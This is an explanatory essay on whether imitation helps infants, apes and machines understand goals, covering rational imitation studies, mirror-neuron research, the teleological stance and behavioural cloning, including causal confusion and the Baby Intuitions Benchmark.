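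In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely again found that infants copied the head touch more often when the adult's hands were free, but only if she had looked at them and called them by name. They think infants expect to learn something when an adult addresses them. When she ignored the infants, it made no significant difference whether her hands were free. The same blanket was present whether she addressed the infants or ignored them, so distraction alone doesn't easily explain the result. However, the ignored infants watched from further away, and more than a third of them still copied the head touch.

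The table gives the percentage of infants who copied the head touch.

| Study | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands under the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 69 | 21 |
| Beisert and colleagues | 71 | 29 |
| Beisert and colleagues, blanket already familiar | – | 73 |
| Király and colleagues, adult addressing the infant | 65 | 24 |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46 | 46 |

Two of the original researchers have since criticized their own explanation. Király and colleagues write that it made the appeal to rationality unfalsifiable, because infants counted as rational whether they copied the head touch or left it out. They now think that infants who see that the demonstrator's hands are free learn an extra sub-goal, which is to light this lamp with the head. In support, they note that only three of 28 infants who copied the act first touched the lamp with the forehead. Others used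 the mouth, nose or cheek, or only brought their heads close. This behavior fits a sub-goal, but we would also expect it from clumsy infants attempting an awkward movement.

Infants also don't always copy an act that the adult chose freely. In Jones's elbow experiment, the adult's hands were free, yet infants of this age hit the cup with their own hands. I think the safest conclusion is that infants sometimes copy an inefficient act when they know an easier one, but that nobody has firmly established that they do so because they have thought about the adult's reasons.

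### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children copy acts that are plainly useless. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed 3- and 4-year-old children and young chimpanzees from an African sanctuary how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where it hit a barrier, and then put it through an opening at the front to fetch the reward. When the box was opaque, the children and chimpanzees could not see that the first step was useless, and both groups copied it. When the box was transparent, they could see the stick hit the barrier. The chimpanzees then mostly skipped the first step, while the children still copied it.

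Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil (2007) called this *over-imitation* and tried to get rid of it. They first trained preschoolers to point out which of an adult's acts were unnecessary, such as tapping a jar with a feather before opening it. The children learned to do this, but still copied the unnecessary steps when they watched an adult open an unfamiliar puzzle box. They did so under time pressure, and even after the experimenter had told them to do only what they had to. Lyons and colleagues concluded that over-imitation comes from a mistaken causal belief: children who see an adult deliberately act on a new object automatically take each act to be part of how the object works.

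This explains why the warning failed, since a child who thinks a step is necessary won't leave it out when asked to do only what is necessary. But "what you have to do" is ambiguous. A child has to say "please" to get a biscuit, though she knows the word doesn't open the tin. She might likewise regard tapping the box as the proper way to do it.

Ben Kenward's 2012 experiment supports that alternative. Children aged three and five watched an adult include an unnecessary act in a task, then saw a puppet leave it out. Most protested, some even after the puppet had reached the goal. A child who believed the act was causally necessary should have changed her mind when the puppet succeeded without it. Király and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that preschoolers treat such acts as norms.

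Children may also copy to get along with someone. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank (2011) had preschoolers watch two adults open the same apparatus, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the children copied the useless steps more often if the adult who had performed them stayed. If the children had only misunderstood the apparatus, it shouldn't have mattered who was in the room. A norm could still be involved, since children might follow a person's rules mainly in front of that person.

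Evidence about whom infants copy doesn't separate these two explanations either. Altınok, Király and Gergely report in *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members* that 14-month-olds watching videos copied the head touch selectively from speakers of their own language. A follow-up with slightly older infants found the effect only with video. Infants might prefer to learn local customs from people who speak their language, or they might just want to be like them.

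Over-imitation still involves some understanding of intentions. The children knew that the adult was trying to get the reward, and on Lyons's account they copied the useless steps because they took them to be deliberate. They lacked a correct idea of what each step contributed. If they were learning a norm, they also understood that people can mean an act to be done in a particular way.

Thomas Zentall and colleagues (1996) let pigeons watch another bird get food either by pecking at a treadle or by stepping on it, and the observers tended to use the method they had seen. We can explain this without supposing that they thought about what the other bird intended, so matching an act probably doesn't require understanding the intention behind it. Tomasello, however, wouldn't call such matching imitation.

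### Apes that respond to goals but copy less

Chimpanzees seem to show understanding of intentions without imitation. Josep Call and colleagues (2004) had a person fail to give chimpanzees food, either because he was unwilling (he teased them with it, for example) or because he was unable (he dropped it, for example). The chimpanzees left sooner and made more fuss when he was unwilling, which suggests that they distinguished someone who was trying to feed them from someone who wasn't.

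Yet chimpanzees often don't copy how others do things. In a 1987 study, Tomasello and colleagues found that chimpanzees that watched another chimpanzee rake in food with a stick became more likely to rake, but didn't copy the two-step technique it used when food got stuck. In 2005, Call, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello showed chimpanzees and children how to open a tube. In one condition, the demonstrator performed the actions without opening it, much as in the failed-attempt test. Overall, the chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, while the children often reproduced the actions.

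If imitation were the main source of goal understanding, we might expect a species that copies less to be much worse at reading goals. A defender of Meltzoff has two good replies. First, the chimpanzees may have learned that certain movements usually come before food, without attributing a goal to anyone. Second, apes do imitate. In the early 1950s Keith and Catherine Hayes trained Viki, a chimpanzee they had raised at home, to copy acts when they said "do this", and later researchers have trained other chimpanzees and orangutans in the same way. The sanctuary chimpanzees also copied the useless step when they couldn't see inside the box. Chimpanzees' preference for results may therefore mean only that they have no reason to copy the details.

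*The direct perception hypothesis* goes further and proposes that seeing a goal makes exact copying less likely. In one experiment it discusses, chimpanzees watched others that researchers had trained to beg with an unfamiliar gesture, but kept holding out an open hand, as chimpanzees normally do. If the hypothesis is right, the observers saw at once that the others were begging and so paid little attention to how. That would explain why chimpanzees skipped the useless step in the transparent box. It doesn't explain why children, who could see the goal just as well, copied that step.

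Beisert and colleagues mention a study that reported rational imitation in chimpanzees raised among humans, and suggest that distraction might explain that result too. If growing up with people helps with both copying and understanding goals, the two abilities could improve together without either causing the other.

### Autistic children

Many autistic children copy others less than their peers do, especially their gestures and facial expressions. If imitation were necessary for understanding intentions, these children should do badly on the failed-attempt test. The study of autistic children's understanding of intentions, desires and beliefs found that they did as well as other children. In 2000, Michelle Aldridge and colleagues reported that young autistic children who were poor at copying gestures could still complete failed acts.

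One reply is that autistic children do imitate, but unevenly. Peter Hobson and Tony Lee (1999) found that autistic adolescents could copy what an adult did with an object but seldom copied his style, such as whether he was gentle or rough. A child who copies actions on objects well enough may have had all the practice that the "like me" hypothesis requires, even if she never copies a wave. Meltzoff can add that his hypothesis depends on the inner match between her acts and other people's, which she might have without showing it.

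The failed-attempt test is also a doubtful measure of what these children understand, because most of its toys make it obvious what one can do with them. Barbara D'Entremont and Aimee Yazbek (2007) instead used the test in which an adult marks one act as deliberate and another as an accident. Autistic children tended to copy both, whereas the other children were more selective. So autistic children seem to understand intentions while copying little on the first test, but on the second they copy faithfully while apparently missing the intention. Perhaps they didn't take the adult's "Whoops!" as a sign of an accident, in which case the second test would be measuring attention to speech.

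### People born without arms

People who could never have made the movements they see provide the clearest test of whether understanding an action means covertly imitating it. If it does, they should have difficulty understanding those movements. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) studied a small group of adults born with no upper limbs or severely shortened ones. Over eight experiments, with some variation between individuals, these adults perceived, predicted, understood and remembered hand and arm actions as efficiently as people with typical limbs.

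One result is particularly hard to explain on the matching view. People tend to perceive a moving arm as slightly further along its path than it is, unless that would put it in an awkward position. Researchers had taken this as a sign that observers simulate the movement with their own motor system, which would reflect what an arm can't comfortably do. The participants born without arms showed the same effect, so they must have learned the limits of arms by watching other people's.

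Defenders can say that these adults match hand actions with some other part of the body. Valeria Gazzola and colleagues (2007) scanned two people born without arms or hands while they watched hand actions, and found activity in brain areas they used to move their feet or mouths. Someone who picks up a cup with her foot may use that ability to understand a hand picking up a cup. This reply is reasonable for goals but less convincing for awkward arm positions, since feet and arms don't bend in the same ways.

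Inner matching may still help when the view is poor. In a 2023 study, Vannuscorps and Caramazza showed actions reduced to a few moving dots to people born without upper limbs. The participants recognized arm actions less accurately than leg actions in these displays, but not in ordinary ones. Matching therefore seems to aid recognition without constituting it. Recognizing an action takes less than attributing an intention, so these experiments refute the constitutive claim most directly for action recognition. They also make it less plausible for intentions, because if people can identify a reach without matching it, there is less reason to think they need matching to work out what the reach is for.

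The causal claim is easier to defend, since imitation might have helped to build the ability in childhood. But these adults never copied a hand action with a hand, so copying of that kind can't have taught them about hands. They did grow up copying voices, faces and perhaps foot movements, and they had strained for things out of reach. They could have got a general idea of trying from those experiences and applied it to hands later. If so, the likeness that matters to a child is in what people are trying to do, and she can find it in someone whose body works quite differently from hers.

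## Can an intention be read from a movement alone?

The adults born without arms recognized hand actions even though they had no hands to match them with. The opposite case matters just as much for imitation. Someone might match an action perfectly and still not know what it was for, because people make the same movement for different reasons.

The philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod used the example of a scalpel to show that the same movement can serve different intentions. Dr Jekyll applies the scalpel to a patient's body to cure him, and Mr Hyde does the same to cause pain. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the Brain*, retell the case with Dr Watson trying to work out each man's intention from how he grasps the scalpel. If the two hands move identically, he can't. Copying the stroke won't help, since he would make the same stroke whichever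 man he copied. Jacob and Jeannerod conclude in *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005) that simulating someone's movements is neither sufficient nor necessary for reading their mind.

One intention can also lead to many movements. Csibra (2007), in *Action mirroring and action understanding*, gives the example of eating an apple. You can bring the apple to your mouth, bring your mouth to the apple, or pick the apple up with a fork. An observer who registers only the path of the hand misses the intention that these movements share.

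The apple example also shows that an action has goals at several levels. Someone closes her fingers to grasp the apple, grasps it to bring it to her mouth, and brings it to her mouth to eat it. Her movement is a better guide to the nearer goals than to the further ones. Watson can see that Jekyll and Hyde both intend to cut, but he can't see why.

### Running an action through one's own motor system

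Some researchers think that observers understand actions by mentally re-enacting them, as Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman proposed in 1998. Jacob (2008), in *What Do Mirror Neurons Contribute to Human Social Cognition?*, breaks their reasoning into steps. Activity in the observer's brain matches activity in the brain of the person acting. This match amounts to simulating the movement without moving. The simulation then lets the observer recognize what the action is for, because she knows what she would be doing if she moved like that. If this is right, part of understanding an action is making an inner copy of it, which would give the constitutive claim a mechanism.

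The main evidence came from *mirror neurons*, brain cells that fire both when a monkey does something, such as grasping food, and when it sees someone else do it. Researchers first described them in 1992 in the premotor cortex of macaques, an area that helps prepare movements. The cells respond to more than the visible movement. They don't fire when an experimenter pretends to grasp something that isn't there, but they fire when a hand reaches behind a screen for food, if the monkey knows the food is there.

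A cell like this might register only that someone is grasping something. In 2005 Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues tested whether some cells also register what the grasp is for. They trained monkeys to grasp an object and then either eat it or put it in a container. In the inferior parietal lobule, another area with mirror neurons, some cells fired more when the monkey grasped the object to eat it, and others when it grasped the object to place it. The monkeys then watched an experimenter do both. The cells showed the same pattern while the experimenter was still only grasping the object.

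In *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System* (2005), Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 adults watching short films. In one film, a hand grasped a cup against an empty background. In others, the hand grasped the cup among things set out for tea, which suggested drinking, or among what was left after tea, which suggested cleaning up. Further films showed the two scenes without a hand. Part of the right inferior frontal cortex, where earlier studies had found mirror activity, responded more to a grasp in a scene than to the grasp or the scene alone. It also responded more to the grasp that suggested drinking than to the one that suggested cleaning up, although its response to the two scenes without a hand did not reliably differ. This area responded alike in the 12 adults told to work out the intention and the 11 who simply watched.

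Iacoboni and colleagues conclude that the motor system works out intentions automatically. They suggest that seeing a grasp in a familiar setting activates cells for the act that usually comes next, such as bringing the cup to the mouth. The response to cleaning up was weaker, they think, because people have more practice at drinking.

Both experiments are fair evidence that these areas respond to what is likely to happen next, but poor evidence that observers get this information from the movement. The adults saw the same mixture of grips in both tea scenes, so they could tell only from the objects on the table whether the person was going to drink or clean up. The monkeys, too, could see whether the object was food and whether there was a container. It is also doubtful that the experiments concern intentions in the full sense. Iacoboni and colleagues treat ascribing an intention as inferring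 the next goal, and an observer could expect someone to bring a cup to his mouth without thinking that he has committed himself to drinking.

### Does the goal come before the match?

Csibra thinks the simulation proposal has the order wrong. To copy an action, even inwardly, the brain has to work out what to copy, by dividing the movement into units and ignoring irrelevant parts, such as what the idle hand is doing. He proposes that the observer first interprets the action as far as she can without her motor system. Her motor system then uses that interpretation to work out how she would do the same thing herself. Csibra calls this *action reconstruction*. It is an inner version of goal emulation, since the observer starts with the goal and derives the movements from it.

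Some of his best evidence comes from cells that don't match the observed movement. About 60% of macaque mirror neurons are only roughly selective. A cell that is active when the monkey grasps with its hand may also fire when the monkey sees someone grasp with the mouth. In another experiment from 2005, Pier Francesco Ferrari and colleagues let monkeys watch people pick up food with sticks for two months. The monkeys never learned to use the sticks, and one didn't try when there was food outside its cage. Yet some of the cells that were active when the monkeys grasped food by hand began to fire when the monkeys saw someone pick up food with a stick. The monkeys had no stick movements of their own to match, so the cells were probably responding to what the stick and the hand both achieved.

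This creates a dilemma for the idea that people understand actions by matching them directly. If mirror neurons copy movements, their activity is little evidence of understanding, because one movement can serve several goals. If they reflect the goal, there is little reason to think that copying the movement revealed it. Jeannerod suggested to Csibra that the dilemma applies to Fogassi's experiment. The monkeys may have grasped slightly differently when they meant to eat, and if the experimenter did too, the cells may have responded to that difference. PsyPost's *Scientists just settled a decades old debate about the brain's mirror neurons* describes recordings from 433 premotor neurons in which mirror activity varied with the details of the movement. Those cells were not in the parietal area that Fogassi studied, but the result makes Jeannerod's suggestion more plausible.

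If the inner match doesn't reveal the goal, it may still help the observer anticipate what comes next. Paola Borroni and colleagues (2005) measured reflexes in people watching someone repeatedly bend and straighten a wrist. The excitability of the observers' own wrist muscles rose and fell at the same rate as the movement, but about 160 milliseconds ahead of it. An inner copy of what they had just seen should have lagged behind. Being slightly ahead helps when walking beside someone or handing them a cup. Jacob similarly holds that the observer identifies the intention by other means, and her motor system then computes which movements would carry it out.

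An inner match could still help an observer check a guess. If she thinks someone is reaching for the salt, she can predict the reach and reconsider if his hand goes elsewhere. Csibra says that Gallese and Goldman originally had this use in mind, and that direct matching replaced it only later. The main difficulty for Csibra's own account is explaining where the first guess comes from.

### Letting context and movement correct each other

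James Kilner, Karl Friston and Chris Frith (2007) used the idea of checking a guess in a theory of mirror neurons based on *predictive coding*. In predictive coding, the brain guesses what is causing its sensations, predicts what it should sense if the guess is right, and uses the difference between prediction and sensation to revise the guess. According to *Understanding Activation Patterns in Shared Circuits*, when we watch someone act, the causes include that person's goals, intentions and motor commands, and the sensations include the sight of the movement.

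In their example, a man in the street suddenly waves his arm. He may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. An observer can use the context to narrow down her guesses and the movement to correct them. If a taxi is approaching, she can start by guessing that he is hailing it, and predict that his arm will stay up and his eyes will follow the car. If he flaps at his ear instead, the prediction fails and she switches to guessing that he is swatting a wasp.

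Kilner and Lemon (2013), in *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, think this answers Jacob and Jeannerod, because the movement no longer has to identify the intention by itself. They add that mirror neurons' activity changes with the observer's viewpoint, and that some fire when there is nothing to see, so the visible movement can't be the only thing driving them. *Learning to understand others' actions* argues that mirror neurons could still contribute to understanding even if they acquire their properties through ordinary associative learning, as Heyes thinks.

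The theory gets round the difficulty by accepting that movement alone is not enough. If Jekyll and Hyde move identically, both guesses predict what Watson sees equally well, and the stroke gives him no reason to prefer either. Csibra expresses the general problem with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a goal, once one has seen the action, to three other probabilities:

p(goal | action) = p(action | goal) × p(goal) / p(action).

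Here p(goal) is how likely the goal was beforehand, p(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act in this way, and p(action) is how likely the action was overall. Dividing the formula for "cure" by the formula for "hurt" cancels p(action) and leaves

p(cure | stroke) / p(hurt | stroke) = [p(stroke | cure) / p(stroke | hurt)] × [p(cure) / p(hurt)].

If the stroke is equally likely from a healer and a sadist, the ratio in the first bracket is 1. Suppose Watson is in an operating theatre, where he thinks curing is 1,000 times as likely as hurting. Watching the stroke should not change those odds.

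### How much movements give away

Ansuini and colleagues reject the assumption that Jekyll and Hyde would move identically. In an experiment Ansuini published in 2008, people grasped a bottle to pour from it, move it, throw it or pass it to someone. Those about to pour extended their middle and ring fingers further than the others did. In another study, people opened their fingers less widely when they meant to move an object than when they meant to pass it to someone.

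Observers can use such differences. Luisa Sartori and colleagues (2011) filmed people reaching for an object to cooperate with a partner, to compete against an opponent, or just for themselves. Viewers could distinguish these intentions without context, and did about as well when they could see only the arm and forearm. Valeria Manera and colleagues reduced the hand to three moving points of light, on the wrist, index finger and thumb, and viewers could still tell social movements from individual ones.

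So real movements are often less ambiguous than the scalpel story implies. But choosing from an experimenter's short list of intentions is much easier than identifying one without a list, and none of these experiments compared the same act done for kind and cruel reasons. Observers also have to weigh clues in the movement against what they already believe. If a particular grip were three times as common among people who mean harm, seeing it would lower Watson's odds in the operating theatre only from 1,000 to 1 to about 333 to 1, so he would still be right to assume that he was watching a surgeon.

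Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, reviewed ten years of research, including studies of patients and of brain stimulation. They conclude that mirror-neuron areas help people distinguish things like types of grip, but not infer intentions. They also find strong evidence that these areas play a causal role in copying body movements, so a brain area can contribute to imitation without helping to infer the purpose of the imitated act.

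Other work supports the same conclusion. Thompson, Bird and Catmur, in *Conceptualizing and testing action understanding*, distinguish identifying an action from identifying its immediate goal or the mental state behind it. They find some evidence that mirror neurons help identify the action, but little that they help identify the goal or the mental state. The brain-imaging study *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* (2022) found that identifying intentions engaged areas that people also use in other tasks about mental states, with no independent response in the mirror areas. The three works are not fully independent, since Catmur co-wrote two of them and held a grant that supported the third.

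However, Patri and colleagues reported in 2020 that temporarily disrupting the inferior parietal lobule made people worse at attributing intentions to actions. That area might detect small differences in movement, which other areas then use to judge the intention. If so, the motor system would have a role in reading intentions, but a smaller one than Iacoboni and colleagues proposed.

### Finding the goal that makes an action efficient

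The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra propose an account that doesn't depend on the observer's body. According to their theory of the *teleological stance*, infants assume that agents pursue their goals as efficiently as the situation allows. An infant who sees an action therefore looks for a goal that the action would efficiently achieve in those surroundings. If a man climbs over a wall, getting to the other side explains the climb, unless there is an open gate next to him. In that case, the infant has to look for another goal. In terms of Bayes' rule, the infant uses efficiency to estimate p(action | goal).

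In 1995 Gergely, Csibra and colleagues tested this with shapes that have no limbs to imitate. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a circle repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach another circle. Once the infants had got used to this, the researchers removed the obstacle, and the circle either jumped as before or went straight to the other one. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though it was more like what they had already seen, as if they had expected the circle to take the shorter route. Other infants, who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way, did not look longer at the jump, so the first group don't seem to have done so just because jumping is more interesting.

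By 2007, researchers had extended the result to younger infants, other animations and other kinds of agent. One replication used human agents and found the effect in 6-month-olds, although the actions included walking, which they were too young to do. Victoria Southgate and Csibra went further and showed infants of 6 to 8 months an action that no human can perform. The infants first saw a hand reach past an obstacle and fetch a ball. The researchers then added a second obstacle. In one film the hand pushed it aside before reaching for the ball, and in the other the arm snaked round both obstacles in an S shape. The infants treated the impossible arm as more in keeping with the earlier reach, apparently because it got to the ball in one step. (This experiment was still unpublished when Csibra described it.)

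These results are strong evidence against the view that infants find goals only by matching other bodies to their own, but they don't exclude every kind of simulation. A 12-month-old has crawled round furniture to reach things, and she might expect the circle to go straight because she would. But she would then be simulating only the choice of route. She would already have assumed the circle's goal, which she could not have learned by copying its movement.

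Toddlers' response to Meltzoff's machine is hard to reconcile with the teleological stance. The goal of separating the dumbbell would have explained the machine's pulls as well as it explained the adult's, yet toddlers who watched the machine seldom pulled the dumbbell apart. Perhaps infants look for a goal only when something seems to adjust to its surroundings, as the circle did when it jumped the obstacle. The machine repeated the same pull, with no sign that it would have acted differently if the situation had changed.

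Efficiency doesn't always identify a single goal, since the same scalpel stroke may serve Hyde's purpose as efficiently as Jekyll's. And if observers can always add something to the goal, such as using one's head to light the lamp, no action will ever count as inefficient. Csibra notes that finding the circle's goal doesn't require crediting the circle with a mind.

### What a copier has to add

Suppose a child copies the adult's pull on the dumbbell exactly. To work out what the pull was for, she first needs some possible goals. The adult might be trying to separate the toy, testing how strong it is, or exercising his arms. The context makes some of these more likely than others. If he has just taken apart two similar toys, separation is a good guess, and if he is in a toy factory with a clipboard, he is probably testing this one.

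The observer also needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. Csibra describes three ways to estimate p(action | goal): from how often the two have gone together in the past, from what the observer would do if she had the goal, and from how efficiently the action would achieve it. Motor simulation (the second) and the teleological stance (the third) are therefore alternative ways of estimating the same quantity, and an observer could use both. Simulation works best for people whose bodies resemble the observer's, while judging efficiency also works for moving shapes such as circles.

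Copying a movement can improve the estimate of the intention behind it. For example, a child who finds the cubes hard to hold may realize that someone trying to separate them might well slip. But copying helps only when the possible goals would make different movements or mishaps likely. Practising the scalpel stroke would teach Watson how hard it is to cut cleanly, but this wouldn't help him tell the two men's intentions apart, because the difficulty is the same for both.

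The child's assumption that people act efficiently may also be false, because people are sometimes clumsy or misinformed. A man who climbs the wall beside an open gate may only want to get to the other side and believe that the gate is locked. A child who assumes that he is being efficient will look for some odd purpose in the climb. Engineers face a formal version of the same problem when they infer a reward function from what someone did.

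## What does a machine learn about goals when it is trained to copy actions?

Engineers can also use behavioural cloning, in which they train a robot to do what the adult did with the dumbbell, and nothing in the procedure refers to what he wanted. The robot might still learn something about his goal if that helps it predict his actions.

### How behavioural cloning works

The engineer first collects demonstrations, which pair each state s with the action a that the person took in it. She then takes a policy with adjustable settings, usually a neural network, and looks for the settings that make the recorded actions most probable. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, she maximizes

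log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_N | s_N)

over all N recorded pairs. After training, the robot observes its state, draws an action from the policy, carries it out, and does the same again from wherever that leaves it.

The logarithm penalizes the policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the recorded action. The penalty is 0.69 points for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 points for a probability of 0.01.

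Suppose the engineer records only failed pulls on the dumbbell. At 30 recorded moments the adult is gripping both cubes and pulling. He goes on pulling at 27 of them, and his hand slides off the end at the other three. If p is the probability that the policy gives to pulling, the sum is 27 log p + 3 log(1 − p), which is largest when p = 0.9. The robot will therefore pull until, after about ten moments on average, it slides a gripper off the end. Unlike most of Meltzoff's toddlers, who left the slip out, the robot copies it as faithfully as the pull, because intended actions and mistakes count equally toward the score.

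What the machine learns depends heavily on what the engineer records as an action. If she records only the force that the adult applied, the recorded action doesn't include the slip. A robot with rubber grippers could then copy the pulls without slipping and separate the toy by accident. Its training would not have taught it to prefer that result to another slip.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis explain that a cloner isn't normally expected to outdo the person it copies, but it can act with nobody present and apply patterns from the demonstrations to cases the demonstrator never met. They also point out how little information each example contains. A driver who turns right at a crossroads may have been nearly certain or nearly undecided, but the record shows only a right turn in both cases. In knowledge distillation, a different method, the learner receives another network's full set of probabilities,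 such as 80% right and 20% left. How strongly someone favours an action is a clue to what they want, but a cloner can infer that strength only from many similar choices.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A cloner trained on successful demonstrations has a different problem. It learns from states that the demonstrator reached, but its own mistakes take it to states that the demonstrator avoided. Careful drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so their records contain few examples of how to steer back from it. A cloner that drifts slightly may then make a larger mistake.

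Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) proved a limit on how much worse a cloner can do than its demonstrator. Suppose a task has T steps, with a loss of at most 1 at each, and the cloner makes a mistake with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits. Its total expected loss then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The cloner could first go wrong at any of the T steps, with a probability of at most about ε at each, and going wrong could ruin up to T steps. If every mistake affected only one step, the extra loss would be Tε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, T²ε is 100 and Tε is 1.

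The larger number is a worst case, and it is uninformative here because a 100-step task can't have more than 100 steps off course. If the cloner had a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and could never recover, it would spend about 37 steps off course on average, which is still far more than one. In many tasks, though, a machine can recover, and the number of steps off course then stays much closer to Tε.

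Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later proposed a remedy in which the machine acts and the person labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. For some years, researchers took the difference between T² and T as a reason to prefer such interactive methods. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the difference isn't fundamental. Ross and Bagnell take the error per step as given, whereas Foster and colleagues ask how many complete demonstrations the learner needs. If the same policy applies at every step, a demonstration of 100 steps provides 100 examples for it, so the error per step can shrink as tasks get longer. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, the learner's shortfall in reward then need grow only in proportion to T, or not at all if the total reward at stake is fixed.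 These results assume that the policy can represent what the demonstrator does and that the set of policies considered isn't too complex.

A machine that knew what the driver was trying to do could work out its own way back from the kerb, whereas a cloner can rely only on similarities between its situation and the recorded ones. But a cloner that stays on course hasn't necessarily learned the goal. If it perfectly copied an adult's failed pulls, it would make no errors in Ross and Bagnell's sense, yet it would slip as often as the adult did.

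### Copying for the wrong reason

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models trained to copy the same driver. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other gets images of only the road. The first model can learn to brake whenever the light is on. That rule fits the recordings well because a driver who is already braking usually keeps braking for a while. If he brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the light predicts his action correctly in 29 of the 30 pictures. But when the model drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second model drives better, even with less information, because it can't rely on the light.

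De Haan and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, because the cloner treats an effect of the action as its cause. They produced it in simple video games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. Cloners given this information predicted recorded play well but played worse than cloners without it. As a remedy, they propose that the machine learn policies that rely on different combinations of cues, then find the right combination by trying the policies out or consulting the expert.

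A driver brakes because he wants to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The machine trained with the dashboard in view can predict nearly all his braking without any information about the pedestrian or his wish to avoid her. Low prediction error on recordings is therefore poor evidence that a machine has learned why the demonstrator acted.

### Why a good predictor might track goals

In these examples every demonstrator has the same goal, so a cloner gains little by representing it. The strongest argument that a machine can learn goals by copying starts with demonstrators who want different things and a record that doesn't state who wants what.

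Let h be the history, meaning everything the machine has seen this person do so far, and let π_g be the policy of people who have goal g. If the history affects the next action only through what it reveals about the goal, the best possible prediction is

P(a | s, h) = Σ_g P(g | h) π_g(a | s).

The formula averages the policies for the different goals, weighting each by how probable that goal is given the history. Suppose a person's earlier choices make goal A 90% likely and goal B 10% likely. People with goal A go left here with probability 0.8, and people with goal B with probability 0.1. The probability that this person goes left is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

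A predictor that ignores the history and treats the goals as equally likely would give a probability of 0.45. If 0.73 is correct, its average loss under the logarithmic score is 0.74 per prediction, compared with 0.58 for the better predictor. Training therefore favours a network that uses the history and updates its predictions after each action. If the person goes right, the probability of goal A falls from 0.9 to 0.67, and the next prediction should reflect that. To predict well in many such situations, a network needs something that works like a running estimate of the person's goal, even though nobody labelled the goals for it.

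Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) found something like this in small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to predict sequences produced by processes with hidden states, and could then roughly recover the probability of each hidden state from the networks' internal activity. The same mathematics applies to inferring goals, though these hidden states weren't goals. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) studied goals more directly with ToMnet, a network that observed simple agents in a grid world and predicted their next moves. Its internal summaries of the agents came to differ according to which object each agent preferred.

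Such a predictor might even pass the failed-attempt test. If it had learned from many people who slipped, tried again and finally pulled a toy apart, then after three slips it could predict another attempt and then success. A robot that carried out those predictions would pull the dumbbell apart. But if most people in the training data had given up after three slips, the robot would put the dumbbell down. It would use people's goal to predict what they do next, which is different from having that goal.

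The estimate may also fail to transfer to new situations. Training distinguishes two goals only where they lead to different behaviour. If someone always fetches a red cup and the red cup is always on the left, "get the red cup" and "go left" predict the record equally well, and they will score the same until somebody moves the cup. Even a network that has identified the right goal may be able to predict how people with that goal behave only in familiar rooms. Predicting what they would do in a new room requires something closer to planning.

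Pedro Ortega and colleagues (2021) pointed out that once a predictor trained in this way starts to act, it can also mistake its own actions for evidence about the person it is copying. In the example above, the machine goes right 27% of the time by chance. If it then updates as it would after seeing a demonstrator go right, it lowers the probability of goal A to 0.67, even though its own move is not evidence about the demonstrator's goal. After a few unlucky choices, it could assign a high probability to the wrong goal and act on it.

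### Testing babies and machines on the same films

Rabinowitz's network was tested on the same kinds of episodes it was trained on, so its success is little evidence that it could handle other kinds. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) designed the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* so that the test episodes differ from the training episodes. Its silent animations show simple shapes moving around a grid seen from above. An observer first watches eight clips in which a shape behaves consistently, then sees two endings. The unexpected ending looks more like the earlier clips, but it makes less sense if the shape has a goal.

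The preference task follows the logic of the sticky-mittens experiment, without the hand. A shape repeatedly goes to one of two objects, which is always in about the same place. After the objects swap places, it takes either a new path to its old object or its old path to the new object. The other tasks test whether the observer

- ties a preference to the particular shape that showed it;
- allows for a preferred object that has become unreachable;
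- predicts efficient routes, but only from shapes that have moved efficiently before;
- predicts that a shape will fetch a key only when a barrier blocks its way.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the films to 11-month-olds over video calls and measured how long they looked at each ending. In a first experiment with 26 infants, the infants looked longer when the shape went to the new object and when a previously efficient shape took a needless detour. Both results held up in a preregistered second experiment with 58 infants, though the object result only just reached significance (p = 0.049). On the remaining four tasks, the infants did not look reliably longer at either ending.

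These null results may be due to the films. Infants had never handled the key, for example, and may not have understood that it removed the barrier. In the task with two agents, the new shape first appeared in one of the endings and may have drawn attention for that reason alone. Still, the infants' successes are impressive given how bare the displays were. Like the film of the jumping circle, they showed no body that the infants could match with their own.

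Gandhi and colleagues trained the models on 28,000 episodes that contained the elements of the tests in simpler combinations. Two models were behavioural cloners, which predicted the next action, and a third predicted the next frame of the video (Video-RNN). One cloner encoded each moment of the earlier clips separately and averaged the results (BC-MLP), while the other processed the moments in order (BC-RNN). The researchers counted a model as correct if its largest prediction error was greater for the unexpected ending than for the expected one, so guessing would give 50%. They left out inverse reinforcement learning because it requires trying actions in the environment, and infants only watch.

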